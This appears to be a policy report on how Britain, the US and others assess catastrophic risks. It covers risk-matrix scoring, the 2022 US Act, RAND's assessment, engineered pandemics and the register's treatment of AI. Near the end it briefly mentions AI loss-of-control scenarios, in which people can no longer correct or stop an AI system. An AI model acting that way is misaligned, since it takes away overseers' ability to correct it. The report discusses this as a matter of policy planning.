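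The Lords committee had complained that a single point on a matrix hides how uncertain the estimate is. Officials now rate their confidence in each score, based on the evidence, the assumptions and outside events that might change the score. On each risk's own page, lines extend from its dot to show the range. The main matrix comparing all the risks, which a minister is most likely to look at, still gives each one a single position. For the most sensitive risks, that position is an average over a group, so readers can't tell how bad the worst risk in the group is.

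Officials also score mainly the harm done inside Britain, even when the event happens abroad. The register includes a "nuclear miscalculation" that does not involve the UK, an entry with no counterpart in the 2020 list. It scores 4 for impact, one point below a failure of the national electricity grid. A nuclear exchange between two other countries could kill millions and still receive a 4 if its effects on Britain were moderate. The researchers would rank it far higher because they count deaths worldwide.

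### A national blackout under both methods

A complete failure of the electricity transmission system is a good test of the new method because it is unlikely and very damaging. Officials gave it the top impact score and a 1–5% chance of happening, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security*.

If the yearly chance is constant, 1–5% over five years is about 0.2–1% a year, so the same blackout would have scored 2 for likelihood under the 2020 method, not 3. Its impact would still have been in the highest band, because the 2020 scale put any national loss of electricity there, however short. The new method therefore moves the blackout one column to the right on the matrix, although it is no more likely than before. Each likelihood band is five times as high as the one below, and the period is now five times as long,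 so almost every hazard with a constant yearly chance moves by one column and their order stays the same.

The new method raises likelihood scores less for attacks than for accidents, because it assesses attacks over two years and accidents over five. Suppose a technical fault and a cyberattack each have a 0.5% chance every year of causing an identical blackout. Under the old method, both would have scored 2. Under the new one, the fault has a 2.5% chance over five years and scores 3, while the attack has a chance of just under 1% over two years and still scores 2. The two kinds of risk are therefore not strictly comparable on the same matrix, although officials say in the register that they are. The different periods always make attacks look less likely relative to accidents. Officials could correct this without any extra forecasting by converting every figure to an average yearly chance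 before plotting it.

The redesign improved the blackout entry in other ways. Officials now add a second scenario when a variant would cause substantially different damage or need different planning. A regional power failure therefore has its own entry, with an impact score of 3, and local planners can prepare for both scenarios.

The redesign did not make the worst blackouts easier to see in the register, because the top band still has no upper limit and officials still discount "highly unlikely variations" before writing the scenario.

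The bottom of the likelihood scale has a similar problem. A score of 1 covers any hazard with less than a 0.2% chance over five years, or about 1 in 2,500 a year. A hazard at the old threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year is 40 times less likely than that but would get the same score. Officials give no minimum likelihood in their chapter on method, so the public can't tell whether they kept the threshold, lowered it or abolished it.

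### Reactions

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed both the framework and the register but asked for more each time. In its response to the framework, it made the clearest request so far on the register's scope. It asked for a horizon of 15 to 25 years for chronic risks that could be catastrophic or existential, and suggested that these "may also need a separate register". None of the 2021 and 2022 packages had included that request. It covers only half the problem, because acute extreme risks would stay in the NSRA, which has shorter horizons.

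In August the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) called the register "a step in the right direction" and listed ten areas for improvement. One was great-power conflict. Officials had published entries for an attack on a NATO ally and a conventional attack on Britain without scoring them, and had written no scenario for a long war between the United States and China. Another was combined risks, such as an attack on a NATO member in the same week as cyberattacks on the grid and the phone network.

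The think tank also pointed out that the register had become less informative about what the government was doing to address each risk. In 2020 every entry had a short section on this, but in 2023 officials replaced these sections with lists of the capabilities that responders might need. A reader could learn that a disaster would require specialist rescue teams, for example, but not whether Britain had any. This would make it hard to judge vulnerability, which the think tank wanted officials to assess for every acute risk.

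ICPEM, a professional institute for civil protection workers, made a more basic version of this complaint. It called the register clear, concise and valuable, but objected that officials discuss vulnerability without accepting that it is the major component of risk. ICPEM traced this view of vulnerability to work published in 1983. On this view, an earthquake is a hazard that becomes a risk because people live in buildings that will fall down, and a government can change only the buildings. ICPEM concluded that the register is mostly a list of hazards and threats.

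This supports the researchers' case for assessing vulnerability but fits less well with their wish to add more extreme events to the list. If vulnerability accounts for most of the risk, officials might do better to study the food supply or the power grid than to write an entry for each event that could destroy either one.

In *UK risk register digest* (2023), Robert Hall, who writes on resilience, noted that a country would normally assess its risks before deciding its strategy, yet the register came out eight months after the Resilience Framework and five months after the new Integrated Review. This is a fair criticism of the public version, because businesses and academics had to comment on the strategy without seeing the current risks. Ministers, however, could have used the classified assessment, which officials had finished in autumn 2022, before both documents.

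### Uptake by the end of 2023

The grades below compare what the researchers and the Lords committee had asked for with what the government had done by December 2023.

| Request | Position in December 2023 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A separate category for extreme risks | Separate processes for acute and chronic risks, and a programme on who owns catastrophic ones | Replaced by something else |
| A horizon of ten years or more | Five years for accidents and hazards, two for attacks; a separate process for long-term challenges | Replaced by something else |
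| A longer impact scale | Top band still starts just above 1,000 deaths | Unanswered |
| Vulnerability assessment | Part of the likelihood score for attacks; an exercise on chronic vulnerabilities; some work on preparedness for acute risks | Adopted in part |
| A Chief Risk Officer | A Head of Resilience inside the Cabinet Office | Replaced by something else |
| An independent institute | No new body; Parliament's existing committees hold departments to account | Declined |

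The grade for the impact scale reflects the researchers' choices as much as the government's. None of their packages made a longer scale a main request, so officials had little to respond to. It would also have been one of the easiest changes on the list, because officials already estimate the deaths in each scenario. Three more bands on the same pattern would have separated a disaster that killed 2,000 people from one that killed 200,000.

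Officials gave two general reasons for keeping the register as it was. First, they wanted the scenarios to support "proportionate planning" by emergency responders, which was also why they had removed chronic risks. Second, they said the NSRA was meant to be a representative selection of risks to support generic planning, not a complete list. Neither reason counts against a separate list of extreme risks for ministers, which local responders would not have to use.

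At the end of the year the government came a little closer to this. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Resilience Framework Implementation Update* (2023) welcomed a Catastrophic Impact Programme, in which officials would decide who owns complex and catastrophic risks and who holds those owners to account. It also welcomed a plan for outside experts to advise regularly on the NSRA. The think tank said the commitments in the update "largely reflect our recommendations", but repeated its requests for a Chief Risk Officer, an independent institute and vulnerability assessments of acute risks.

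The Catastrophic Impact Programme could find owners for risks that had none, but the owner of a risk left out of the NSRA would still have no score to support a funding request.

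## Proposals and results in other countries, 2020 to 2026

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers in Britain tried to persuade officials to widen an existing risk register. Supporters of a similar reform in the United States went to Congress, which passed a law in December 2022 requiring an assessment devoted entirely to global catastrophic and existential risks. The law set a thirty-year horizon and required officials to include even very unlikely threats, two changes that the British researchers were still seeking. It is unclear whether officials have done the planning that was supposed to follow.

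### How Congress wrote the law

Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in the US Senate on 23 June 2022. Portman was the senior Republican on the homeland security committee and Peters, a Democrat, was its chairman, which probably helped the bill advance. The committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 3 August. Michael McCaul, a Republican, and Dina Titus, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. Congress then added a revised text to the annual defence bill, which became law on 23 December.

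It is hard to tell how much researchers influenced the bill. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs cited two bodies on the need for a law in its report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). One was the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that publishes reports on catastrophic risks. The other was the National Intelligence Council, which studies long-term trends for the American intelligence agencies. The council thought that such catastrophes were hard to foresee and expensive to prepare for, but that planning could still provide some resilience.

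Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Mike Rogers, argued for the bill in Breaking Defense, a military news site. Carson had also been Under Secretary of the Army, and Rogers had chaired the House intelligence committee. They pointed out that NASA tracked asteroids, the health department prepared for pandemics and the State Department worked on arms control, but each agency had its own priorities, resources and sense of urgency. The government had never assessed these dangers together. Its continuity plans cover things like bunkers and emergency communications. Carson and Rogers called these plans the country's "last line of defense" and wanted the government to test them against the results of the assessment.

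*A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argued partly from cost, comparing the more than $16 trillion that Covid-19 had cost the United States with the $65 billion that the White House estimated would help prevent the next pandemic. On those figures, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another such pandemic by about 0.4 percentage points. This is a good argument for preventing pandemics, but the bill was about assessing and planning for them. The Congressional Budget Office, which prices bills for Congress, did not estimate what agencies would spend to carry it out.

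Congress made several changes between the committee's version and the final law:

| | Committee's bill | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | The President, with a new interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| Assessment | Within a year, then every ten years | The same |
| Continuity plans | A separate report on whether they are adequate for the risks in the assessment | Nothing |
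| Publication | An unclassified assessment and a public strategy, with classified additions allowed | No requirement |
| Intelligence agencies | The Director of National Intelligence sits on the committee | Not on the list of officials to consult |

When Portman and Peters introduced the bill, it required officials to produce only one assessment, a requirement the committee later strengthened.

The final law omits the review of continuity plans that was one of Carson and Rogers's main reasons for supporting the bill. The change in who is in charge may matter even more, because the Secretary of Homeland Security, unlike the President, cannot order the Pentagon and the energy department to cooperate. Congress specified that the Secretary gets no new authority except to coordinate and help develop the assessments and reports. British ministers had worried that a Chief Risk Officer would weaken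 departments' accountability, a problem Congress avoided by giving nobody power over the other departments.

### Definitions and the contents of the assessment

The U.S. Code, the official collection of federal laws, defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Most researchers would also include a permanent collapse of civilization. The Code defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress set no minimum number of deaths, so an official could argue either way about whether Covid-19 qualifies. It killed far less than 10% of the world's population, the threshold that many papers use.

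Congress defined a "threat" even more loosely. A threat qualifies if it could cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure. The wording does not require the failure to be global, so a very long blackout in the United States alone might count.

The law's examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, asteroid or comet impacts, and accidental or deliberate threats from emerging technologies. It does not list solar storms, although Peters had mentioned solar flares in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*.

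Under the next part of the U.S. Code, each assessment must contain, among other things:

- expert estimates of the total risk over the next thirty years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences
- an analysis of the most concerning threats, with the same separate figures where these are feasible and credible, and an account of the uncertainties
- a comprehensive list of threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood"
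- a forecast of whether and why the risk will change significantly over the next ten years
- an explanation of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess these risks, and how further research or money might help.

The comprehensive list has no likelihood threshold, so officials can't leave out a catastrophe for being rarer than once in 100,000 years, as the British rules once required them to. Adding a risk, such as the explosion of a nearby star, also takes little effort because officials don't have to plan for it.

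The estimate of total risk is the most ambitious item and probably the least useful. If six independent hazards each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over thirty years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.9%. If the true figure for one hazard is 10%, the total rises to about 14%. Experts often disagree about AI or engineered pathogens by much more than a factor of ten, so the total would mostly depend on which experts officials asked. The separate analyses are more informative because readers can see which figures are guesses.

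### Planning for the worst conditions

Congress also required the Secretary to add an annex to each federal interagency operational plan with a strategy for keeping civilians alive after a catastrophe. The strategy must provide for basic needs such as food, water, shelter, communications and sanitation, and describe how federal officials would work with states, charities and allied countries.

The law also lists the conditions that planners have to assume:

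- Several kinds of critical infrastructure have failed, possibly including power, transport, water and healthcare.
- State and local governments are equally affected or "largely inoperable".
- The emergency is too big for them to handle, even under the usual disaster relief laws.
- The armed forces are busy with a conflict or cannot help much for some other reason.

In Britain, the state's budget had influenced how severe the scenarios were. Here the legislators fixed the severity in advance, so an official can't make the conditions milder to suit the budget. They also left the cause open. A nuclear war or a supervolcano could produce these conditions, and the same food stocks would help after either. This is close to the general resilience that the House of Lords committee wanted, but for a much bigger shock.

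The drawback is that planners may find the task hopeless. If power, hospitals, local government and the army are all unavailable, the most practical advice may be to keep supplies at home. Congress seems to have expected this, since the strategy must promote personal readiness and "non-reliance on government relief". The annex would also do little to prevent a catastrophe, as Congress left prevention to whatever the assessment might recommend.

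### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security gave the assessment to a research centre that RAND, a large non-profit research organisation, runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, and collisions with asteroids or comets. These match the law's examples, except that AI replaces emerging technologies in general. The public version came out after the law's deadline of 23 December 2023.

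The researchers assessed each hazard separately, describing its present risk and how that risk might change over the next decade. Unlike a matrix, a written assessment leaves room to explain why specialists disagree. But six chapters are harder to compare than six points on a matrix, so a minister may not be able to tell which hazard should get additional funding.

Willis and colleagues found that overall global catastrophic risk had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising over the coming decade. They did not expect the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes to grow, so the increase must come mainly from the other four hazards. Human activity contributes to all four.

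A finding that a risk is growing can be sound even when nobody knows how large the risk is. If two hostile countries build more warheads and stop talking to each other, nuclear war becomes more likely, whether the annual chance started at 0.1% or 1%. The finding also supports the British researchers' complaint about short time horizons, which do the most harm when a danger is growing. It is less useful for setting budgets, because a risk can double and still be very small.

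Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who reviewed the assessment for AEI, a think tank in Washington, thought it was well done. He noted that its climate chapter does not identify climate change as an existential risk. On his reading, the researchers thought the consequences of climate change were serious but local and regional. The law's definition partly explains why the chapter does not call it existential, since the definition excludes a climate disaster that permanently wrecked civilisation but left survivors. Regional harms can still add up, since harvest failures in several regions in the same year could cause a famine across much of the world.

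RAND's role resembled that of the outside institute proposed in *Future Proof*, but RAND was less independent because the department that commissioned its work was also responsible for acting on it. RAND's contract covered a single study, so it had no continuing role.

### What happened after the assessment

Congress set no deadline for the annex. FEMA must lead a national exercise to test the strategy within a year of the annex being ready, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. Because both deadlines depend on the annex being finished, the department could put off all three tasks indefinitely without missing either one.

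One organised group, the global catastrophic risk advocacy organisation Global Shield, supported the law. In September 2024 it held a summit where members of Congress met people from FEMA and RAND to discuss how to implement the law. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, had helped launch Global Shield with a $550,000 grant.

It is unclear whether FEMA has since produced the annex or held the exercise. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because Congress had removed the requirement to publish the strategy. According to Legis1's summary of a report by Congress's research service, the government does not publish the results of its national-level exercises either. Outsiders would have to ask the committees that receive the reports whether the government had met its obligations.

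FEMA has also had a difficult two years. In January 2025 President Trump set up a council to review the agency. The council's report was due that December, but he extended the deadline to March 2026, and then a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security threatened the new date, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Shutdown Puts High-Profile Report on FEMA in Limbo* (2026). The report came out on 7 May. In a briefing five days later, the Nevada Office of Emergency Management (2026) reported 118 days of departmental shutdowns, a smaller federal response force and changes in FEMA's leadership.

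The new policy also conflicts with the law's assumptions. Nevada's officials summed up the federal position as "States own disasters" and expected help from FEMA only for truly significant events. A global catastrophe would qualify, but the annex has to assume that state governments have largely stopped working, so a plan that relies on them would fail in the case Congress had in mind. However, the Nevada briefing listed emerging threats and continuity of government among the new priorities, and either could give FEMA a reason to write the annex.

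In March 2025 Trump signed an executive order that called for a National Resilience Strategy and a National Risk Register. NHMA's *Agency and White House Updates*, a bulletin for people who work on reducing disaster damage, forecast that states might set more of their own planning requirements and measure their performance against the strategy. The order said the register would cover natural and hostile threats to national infrastructure. Officials could use it to assess a solar storm, which is not among the examples in the 2022 law, but a pandemic might not fit because it does not physically damage infrastructure.

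### Boyd and Wilson's critique in New Zealand

Matt Boyd, an independent researcher in New Zealand, and Nick Wilson, a public health professor at the University of Otago, have written about extreme risks since before Covid-19. Their early work was international, including *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers* (2020), which examined how often existential risks came up at the United Nations. They found 97 mentions, of which 67 were about nuclear war and very few were about AI, synthetic biology or supervolcanoes.

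In a peer-reviewed paper and an online summary in 2023, Boyd and Wilson examined five countries' national risk assessments and found that they appeared to include few, if any, global catastrophic or existential risks. They noted that Kevin Kohler had reached the same conclusion in a separate study of nine. The gap in the British register was therefore normal, even among governments that assess their risks carefully.

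Boyd and Wilson's main criticism concerned the assumptions behind risk rankings. Officials have to make several choices before they can rank risks, and the published results rarely explain or justify them. The British researchers had already written a great deal about one of these choices, the time horizon. Boyd and Wilson added others, and simple numbers show how much each can matter.

Governments usually discount future harm, counting it for less than present harm. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a disaster that kills 1,000 people fifty years from now counts as 87 deaths and ranks below one that kills 200 people today, but at 1% it counts as 608 deaths and ranks well above it.

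The expected toll of a global catastrophe depends on whose lives officials count. Suppose human extinction has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year. The expected toll is 50 deaths a year if officials count only New Zealand's population of about 5 million, and 80,000 if they count all 8 billion people alive. Including people not yet born would make the figure much larger, but only if officials decided that losing future generations is a harm.

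If nine out of ten eruptions of a volcano kill 100 people and the tenth kills 10,000, a department could defend a scenario with 100 deaths (the typical eruption), 1,090 (the average) or 10,000 (the worst).

Suppose one danger kills 300 people every year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 2 million. The rarer danger has an expected toll of 200 deaths a year, so a government that ranks risks by expected deaths will place it below the other, while one that mainly wants to avoid ruin will place it first.

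Boyd and Wilson also criticised the coloured matrix because it can make very different risks look alike. For example, an event with a 0.01% chance of killing a million people has about 67 times the expected deaths of one with a 30% chance of killing five. On the British scales, the first scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for deaths, and the second scores 5 and 1. If officials colour the squares by multiplying the two scores, both events get the same colour. A scatterplot with labelled axes would show the difference, though readers would need to understand logarithmic scales.

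Boyd and Wilson found that extreme risks are far more important than their absence from national registers would suggest, even under conservative assumptions. They used a substantial discount rate, counted only people alive at the time of the disaster, and kept to simple measures of probability and impact. This is their most useful result because an official can accept it without sharing their views about future generations, although the official still has to accept their probabilities, which are as uncertain as everyone else's.

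### Asking the public

Boyd and Wilson concluded that officials should not make these choices alone. They proposed a public tool for exchanging information between the government and everyone else, in which people could explore the risks, see the assumptions and respond to them, and they built a demonstration of its first part. They wanted a government to settle the assumptions and check that it had included all the important risks before ranking them or discussing spending.

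The order makes sense because, if officials publish a ranking first, the public will argue about individual entries and few people will notice that the discount rate determined half of them.

The proposal also helps separate questions of fact from questions of value. A volcanologist knows more than most people about how often large eruptions happen, but has no special authority on whether a death in fifty years matters less than a death today, or whether New Zealand should count deaths in Indonesia. The British researchers had mostly asked for more experts, though the Cambridge submission of 2021 also called for citizens' assemblies.

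However, given a real choice, the public may disagree with the researchers. People might decide that their government should count only its own citizens and look ten years ahead. Such a register would have more public support than the present ones but could still omit most extreme risks. The conservative test suggests that some extreme risks would qualify anyway, but New Zealanders might reasonably care more about earthquakes. Secrecy is also a practical problem, because citizens can't debate the assumptions behind entries that officials won't show them. Public discussion would be easy for volcanoes and pandemics but much harder for attacks.

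It is not clear how New Zealand's officials responded, or whether they changed their own assessment as a result.

### Proposals to copy the American law

Boyd was also enthusiastic about the American Act. He thought every country could adopt something like it, and the people in charge of each national assessment could then meet to coordinate. This would suit a small country like New Zealand, which can't prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic abroad. If a dozen governments each hire their own experts on supervolcanoes, they will mostly repeat the same work. They could instead share one estimate of how likely an eruption is, and each study how its own food supply would cope.

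Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research and advocacy organisation for the Spanish-speaking world, made the most specific proposal of this kind. It reviewed the American law alongside other countries' legislation and recommended that Spanish-speaking countries consider similar laws. It is unclear whether any government replied. Copying the American law directly might not suit these countries. RAND already had a research centre working for the American department, while a smaller country might have to pay foreign experts or rely on a few academics. The American annex also depends on plans for a large federal system, and many Spanish-speaking countries have a single central government.

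In Australia, the best-known advocate is Rumtin Sepasspour, a co-founder of Global Shield and a visiting fellow at the Australian National University. Sepasspour has published a report with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, on "all-hazards" policy, or measures that address many catastrophic risks at once. The report is more a general guide for governments than a request to change Australia's national risk assessment.

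### A law or a register

The American law and a standing register such as Britain's can meet different requests:

| Request | American law | Standing register |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme risks in a category of their own | Yes, they are the only subject | Possible, if officials keep them apart from everyday emergencies |
| A horizon of ten years or more | Thirty years, with a ten-year forecast | Possible, but emergency planners also need a short one |
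| Very unlikely risks | Included, whatever their likelihood | Included only if the threshold allows it |
| Comparison with floods, attacks and blackouts | No | Yes, on one scale |
| A department responsible for each risk | No | Yes |
| A check on existing defences | Only through an exercise | Possible for every entry |
| Frequent updates | Every ten years | Whenever officials revise it |

The ten-year gap between assessments is a serious weakness for new technologies. If the next assessment comes in December 2033, it will be too late for a technology that appears in 2025 and becomes lethal in 2032. RAND's thirty-year horizon would help only if its researchers had foreseen the technology in 2024. A register with a five-year horizon and a new edition every year or two would include it by about 2027 or 2028, though that might still be too late to build some defences. An assessment every ten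 years is frequent enough for asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose risk hardly changes.

A law is harder to undo than a presidential order. The American Act passed under President Biden, and PolicyRisk's *§821 Definitions*, a copy of the law updated on 22 September 2026, still included it twenty months into Trump's second term. Only Congress can repeal the Act, but the next president could cancel the National Risk Register that Trump ordered in 2025 without Congress.

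The law is still in force, but some of the people who should carry it out are gone. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate the assessment with the head of the Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. The emergency agency that has to run the exercise has also lost staff. These duties have no deadline, budget or public report, so they can lapse without being repealed.

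Britain's register has survived several prime ministers and two changes of governing party since 2008, mainly because departments and local planners use it in their work. Its contents are much less secure. Without a vote in Parliament, officials shortened its time horizon from five years to two, then restored it to five for most risks. In 2022 they removed the chronic risks. If a minister added a section on extreme risks, a successor could remove it just as easily.

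A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring every edition of a register to assess extreme risks over a long horizon. Existing staff could do the work, and a new minister could not quietly drop the subject. Officials who disliked the duty could still meet it with a few vague paragraphs, so the law would also need to specify what the assessment must cover, as Congress did for the one it required, and set a deadline for each later step.

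## Engineered pathogens and AI in the British register, 2020 to 2026

*Future Proof* gave only two hazards their own chapters, biosecurity and AI, and the government responded to them very differently. By 2026 officials had rewritten the pandemic scenario to cover any unknown pathogen, and ministers had promised nearly £3 billion for biological security. AI first appeared in the register in 2023, but there is no sign that any edition up to December 2026 contains an emergency scenario caused by an AI system or mentions the possibility of losing control of one.

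### The requests on biology

Ord and colleagues wanted Britain to prepare for diseases that escape from a laboratory or are deliberately released, because these could be worse than natural ones. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and those that quickly kill or disable their hosts often spread less. Somebody designing a pathogen could combine traits that rarely occur together in nature, such as a high fatality rate and a long infectious period without symptoms. Humanity has also survived natural diseases for hundreds of thousands of years, which is some reassurance about natural diseases but not about engineered ones. By Ord's estimates, an existential catastrophe in the next century is more than 300 times as likely to come from an engineered pandemic as from a natural one.

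*Future Proof* called for a single body responsible for all biological threats. It also called for companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen their orders. Screening means comparing the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. This might stop an attacker early, whereas most other defences only work once people are ill.

### Pandemics and biological attacks in the register

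After Covid-19, officials replaced the influenza scenario with what the Cabinet Office calls "a more generic pandemic scenario", which appeared in the 2023 register. The scenario now allows for all five routes by which diseases spread, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Smaller outbreaks, such as Ebola or hantavirus, still have their own entry.

Biological attacks share their entries with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. In the UK Government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials listed these under terrorism. In its guide to the 2026 edition, the UK government mentions them under terrorist and state threats and gives them three numbered entries, which have quite different positions on the matrix:

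| Entry in 2026 | Impact | Likelihood | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic from an unknown pathogen | 5 | 5–25% | Five years |
| Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease | 4 | 5–25% | Five years |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack (risk 7) | 5 | Under 1% | Two years |
| The same (risk 8) | 2 | 5–25% | Two years |
| The same (risk 9) | 4 | 1–5% | Two years |

The guide has no separate score for biological weapons, so a reader can't tell whether the catastrophic entry is mainly about a pathogen, a nerve agent or a nuclear device.

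The guide's list of the most significant risks doesn't include a laboratory accident. That would be consistent with the old rule, which let officials leave out a scenario if another entry already captured its consequences. An escaped virus that spread around the world would strain hospitals as a natural one would, and preparations for "disease X" would cover much of what was needed.

This reasoning works for responding to a pandemic but not for preventing one. Preventing a disease that comes from animals means watching farms and markets, while preventing one that comes from a laboratory means safety rules, inspections and perhaps limits on some experiments. The health department, which wrote the pandemic entry, is a sensible choice to manage hospital beds and vaccines, but not the obvious one to supervise companies that sell DNA.

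The UK Government covers the technology itself in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It lists "the expansion of engineering biology", the redesign of living things for practical use, among 26 long-term problems. The government therefore treats an engineered pathogen partly as a chronic risk, partly as a kind of attack and partly as a pandemic. This need not be a problem, provided somebody is responsible for putting the parts together.

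### An engineered pandemic inside the pandemic entry

The pandemic scenario implicitly covers engineered diseases, since the pathogen can be anything, but it may not cover the worst of them well.

In the 2026 scenario, half the population, about 33 million people, falls ill. On the 2023 impact scale, a disease that killed one in 30,000 of those who fell ill would get the same score as one that killed one in three. According to the guide, the share who fall ill could be higher or lower, but it gives no fatality rate.

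The worst version is also hard to see in likelihood scores. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over a century is about 0.17% over five years if the risk is constant. That would score 1 in an entry of its own. In a pandemic entry with a likelihood of 5–25%, it would be at most about a thirtieth of the total, too little to notice.

An engineered pandemic could still account for a large share of the expected deaths. If it killed everyone in Britain, a 0.17% chance, based on Ord's figure, would amount to about 114,000 expected deaths over five years. At the register's likelihood, a pandemic that killed 820,000 people, as officials assumed for influenza in 2019, would amount to between 41,000 and 205,000 expected deaths. If Ord's figure is ten times too high, the engineered pandemic would amount to about 11,000, which is still a large number for a risk with no entry in the register. Even if officials distrust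 both figures, they could add a second pandemic scenario, as they did for a regional blackout, because an engineered pandemic could cause different damage and need different planning.

### What the Biological Security Strategy took up

The Lords committee had asked the government to renew its biological security strategy, and the government published a new one in 2023. The Cabinet Office says the strategy aims to make Britain resilient by 2030 to "a spectrum of biological risks" and a world leader in responsible innovation. The government has since held its largest ever national pandemic exercise and started a new approach to biosurveillance, the monitoring meant to detect outbreaks early.

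In July 2026 ministers said departments were on track to deliver all the strategy's medium-term commitments by 2028, but no independent auditor of the kind the researchers wanted has checked this. Defence Online (2026) reported the two largest sums, about £1 billion for health protection measures alongside a new pandemic preparedness strategy and £1.83 billion for a Network of National Biosecurity Centres. *Future Proof*'s £8.3 million a year mostly excluded this kind of spending.

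The network consists of several funded centres, whereas the similar-sounding National Centre for Biosecurity that the three organisations requested in 2022 would have been one body answerable for every biological threat. The closest equivalent to such a body is the COBR Directorate, which the government formed in the Cabinet Office in 2025 by merging its long-term resilience staff with its crisis managers. It leads the whole resilience system, including biological security, but a lead department is still responsible for each risk.

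In October 2024, the science department published screening guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA and for their customers. The guidance was voluntary, a serious weakness because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Even if nine in ten suppliers follow it, it may stop far fewer than 90% of malicious orders. It is unclear whether ministers have since decided to make screening compulsory.

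### The requests on AI

In 2021 Ord and colleagues mostly asked the government to understand AI better. They wanted it to track AI progress, hire technical staff, support safety research and promise to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but they did not ask for an AI entry in the register.

The government has largely met the requests about understanding AI. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models, in some cases before companies release them, and studies how well safety methods work. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. This falls a little short of the request, since an AI system could still supply the information a human uses to decide.

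In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, build a system for collecting and responding to reports of AI incidents. The system would start with the most urgent gap and might eventually collect reports from all of Britain's regulators. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the proposal, compared the system with incident reporting in aviation and medicine, and said the lack of one was "leaving the UK government blind". According to Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*, a central hub was also meant to speed up investigations and give early warning of larger harms.

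Incident reports would also help officials write AI scenarios, because they have little data or precedent to work from. A few years of reports on small failures would give them something to extrapolate from, though they would learn less about the kind of failure that isn't preceded by smaller ones.

In September 2025 the think tank followed this with a report on how well prepared Britain was for AI security incidents. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the lawyer Tom Whittaker summarises its concern as a growing risk of major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure or misuse by malicious actors.

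Ministers were slow to commit themselves. In October 2026 they announced that they were preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI and looking at how to identify and report such incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that there was no timetable and no obligation on developers, and that reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack. This limit would matter a great deal, because a water company can report that its pumps have stopped, but only the developer may know that its model behaved strangely a week earlier.

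On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, went somewhat further, proposing four principles for an international agreement. One is that developers should be open about what they know and quick to report incidents, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That is a negotiating aim for 2027, and Britain still has no reporting system of the kind the think tank described.

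### AI's place in the register

The government acknowledged the long-term risk of AI before it added AI to the register. The 2020 register did not include AI, but the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk noted in its 2022 companion paper that the first National AI Strategy had recognised the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from ours.

AI first appeared in the register in August 2023, among the chronic risks. Officials listed increased misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness as examples of its effects, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed in 2023 UK National Risk* (2023). Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers didn't know what to do about it. He wanted a sub-committee of the National Security Council to follow the risk. Jones, by then a minister,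 presented the 2026 register to Parliament, with AI still listed as a chronic risk. In November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

By 2025 the *Chronic Risks Analysis* had a chapter on AI, under the heading "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". The 2025 register referred to AI only as a chronic risk, according to a minister's answer in February 2026.

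The MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that officials keep all the register's risks under review and that the science department has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say whether the next national register would include them.

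The next register came out that July. Officials announced several additions connected to AI, but none is an AI failure. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links the new entries on cyberattacks against data centres, water systems and the police to the rapid spread of AI. In the guide, the UK government says AI can automate such attacks and make them faster and easier to launch. It still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and drug-resistant infections. Departments must now show how AI and the other chronic risks worsen their acute risks.

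### Chronic risk or emergency

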